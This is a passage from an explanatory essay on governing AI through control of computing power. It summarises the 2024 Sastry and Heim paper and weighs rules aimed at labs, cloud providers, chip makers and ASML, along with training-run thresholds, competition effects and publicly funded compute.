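| TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | Most of the world's advanced AI chips |

The best-known case for using computing power to control AI is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. It gives four reasons: large data centers are hard to hide, an owner can deny someone access to a chip, officials can measure computing power, and a few companies control key steps in making the chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

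Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control. Governments could see who is developing powerful AI, for example by requiring cloud companies to report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could direct compute toward beneficial projects. They could also enforce rules, perhaps with chips that work only with authorization or that can't be linked into very large clusters. The coauthors disagree about which of these ideas are desirable, and some still needed basic research in 2024.

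Rules for the labs would be the most precisely targeted, covering the companies that build the most capable models and leaving alone most other users of AI chips, such as hospitals and advertisers. But they would miss smaller companies that run open-weight models, and American rules wouldn't directly bind Chinese labs. A copied or stolen model also needs far less compute to run than to train. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments need to oversee development as well as use.

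A threshold based on the size of a training run is easy to state but quickly becomes outdated. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Anthropic has said it trained most of its frontier models with no more than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level would already miss many leading models. A rule based on a company's total compute would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover companies that use their chips for other things.

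Rules for owners would cover much more. The large cloud companies know who rents their chips and could report unusually large customers. They also compete with the labs they would be reporting on, so Sastry and colleagues' warning about leaks of commercial secrets is especially relevant. The rules would also need to cover smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, or customers could move to them.

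Rules for chip makers have the widest reach but apply only to chips not yet sold. This limit matters less when the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips sold after a rule took effect would make up about 62 percent of the total after one year and 85 percent after two. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, they would be only a third of the total after one year. Buyers can also evade such rules, as they have by smuggling chips into China despite American export controls.

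ASML is an even narrower point of control because it is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Sastry and colleagues expect any substitutes chip makers find to be much less efficient. A restriction on ASML would take longer to affect AI because factories could keep using the machines they already have.

Concentration of computing power helps regulators but harms competition. Sastry and colleagues report that Britain's competition authority and communications regulator and the US Federal Trade Commission were exploring ways to increase competition in chips and cloud computing. Such an inquiry would need a better measure of market power than a lab's 11 percent share of world compute, which would look harmless. The leading labs compete with one another for users, and a smaller rival may depend on Google, Amazon or Microsoft for chips while competing with that company's own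 models.

AI 2027 predicted that the pressure on smaller companies would increase, with the share of the world's compute owned by American companies outside the largest few falling from 18 to 9 percent by the end of 2027. More chip designers and cloud companies would mean better terms for small labs, but would also give regulators more companies to monitor.

Controls on compute could give too much power to whoever runs them. To reduce that risk, Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small amounts of compute, protecting users' privacy, reviewing the controls regularly and giving those affected a fair process. A government could also pay for compute that smaller labs and universities can use. For example, renting one percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, or 160,000 H100e, would cost about $1.8 billion a year at $1.30 an hour each. That much compute would be nearly seven times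 the capacity of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, and enough for about two training runs the size of Astra's each year.
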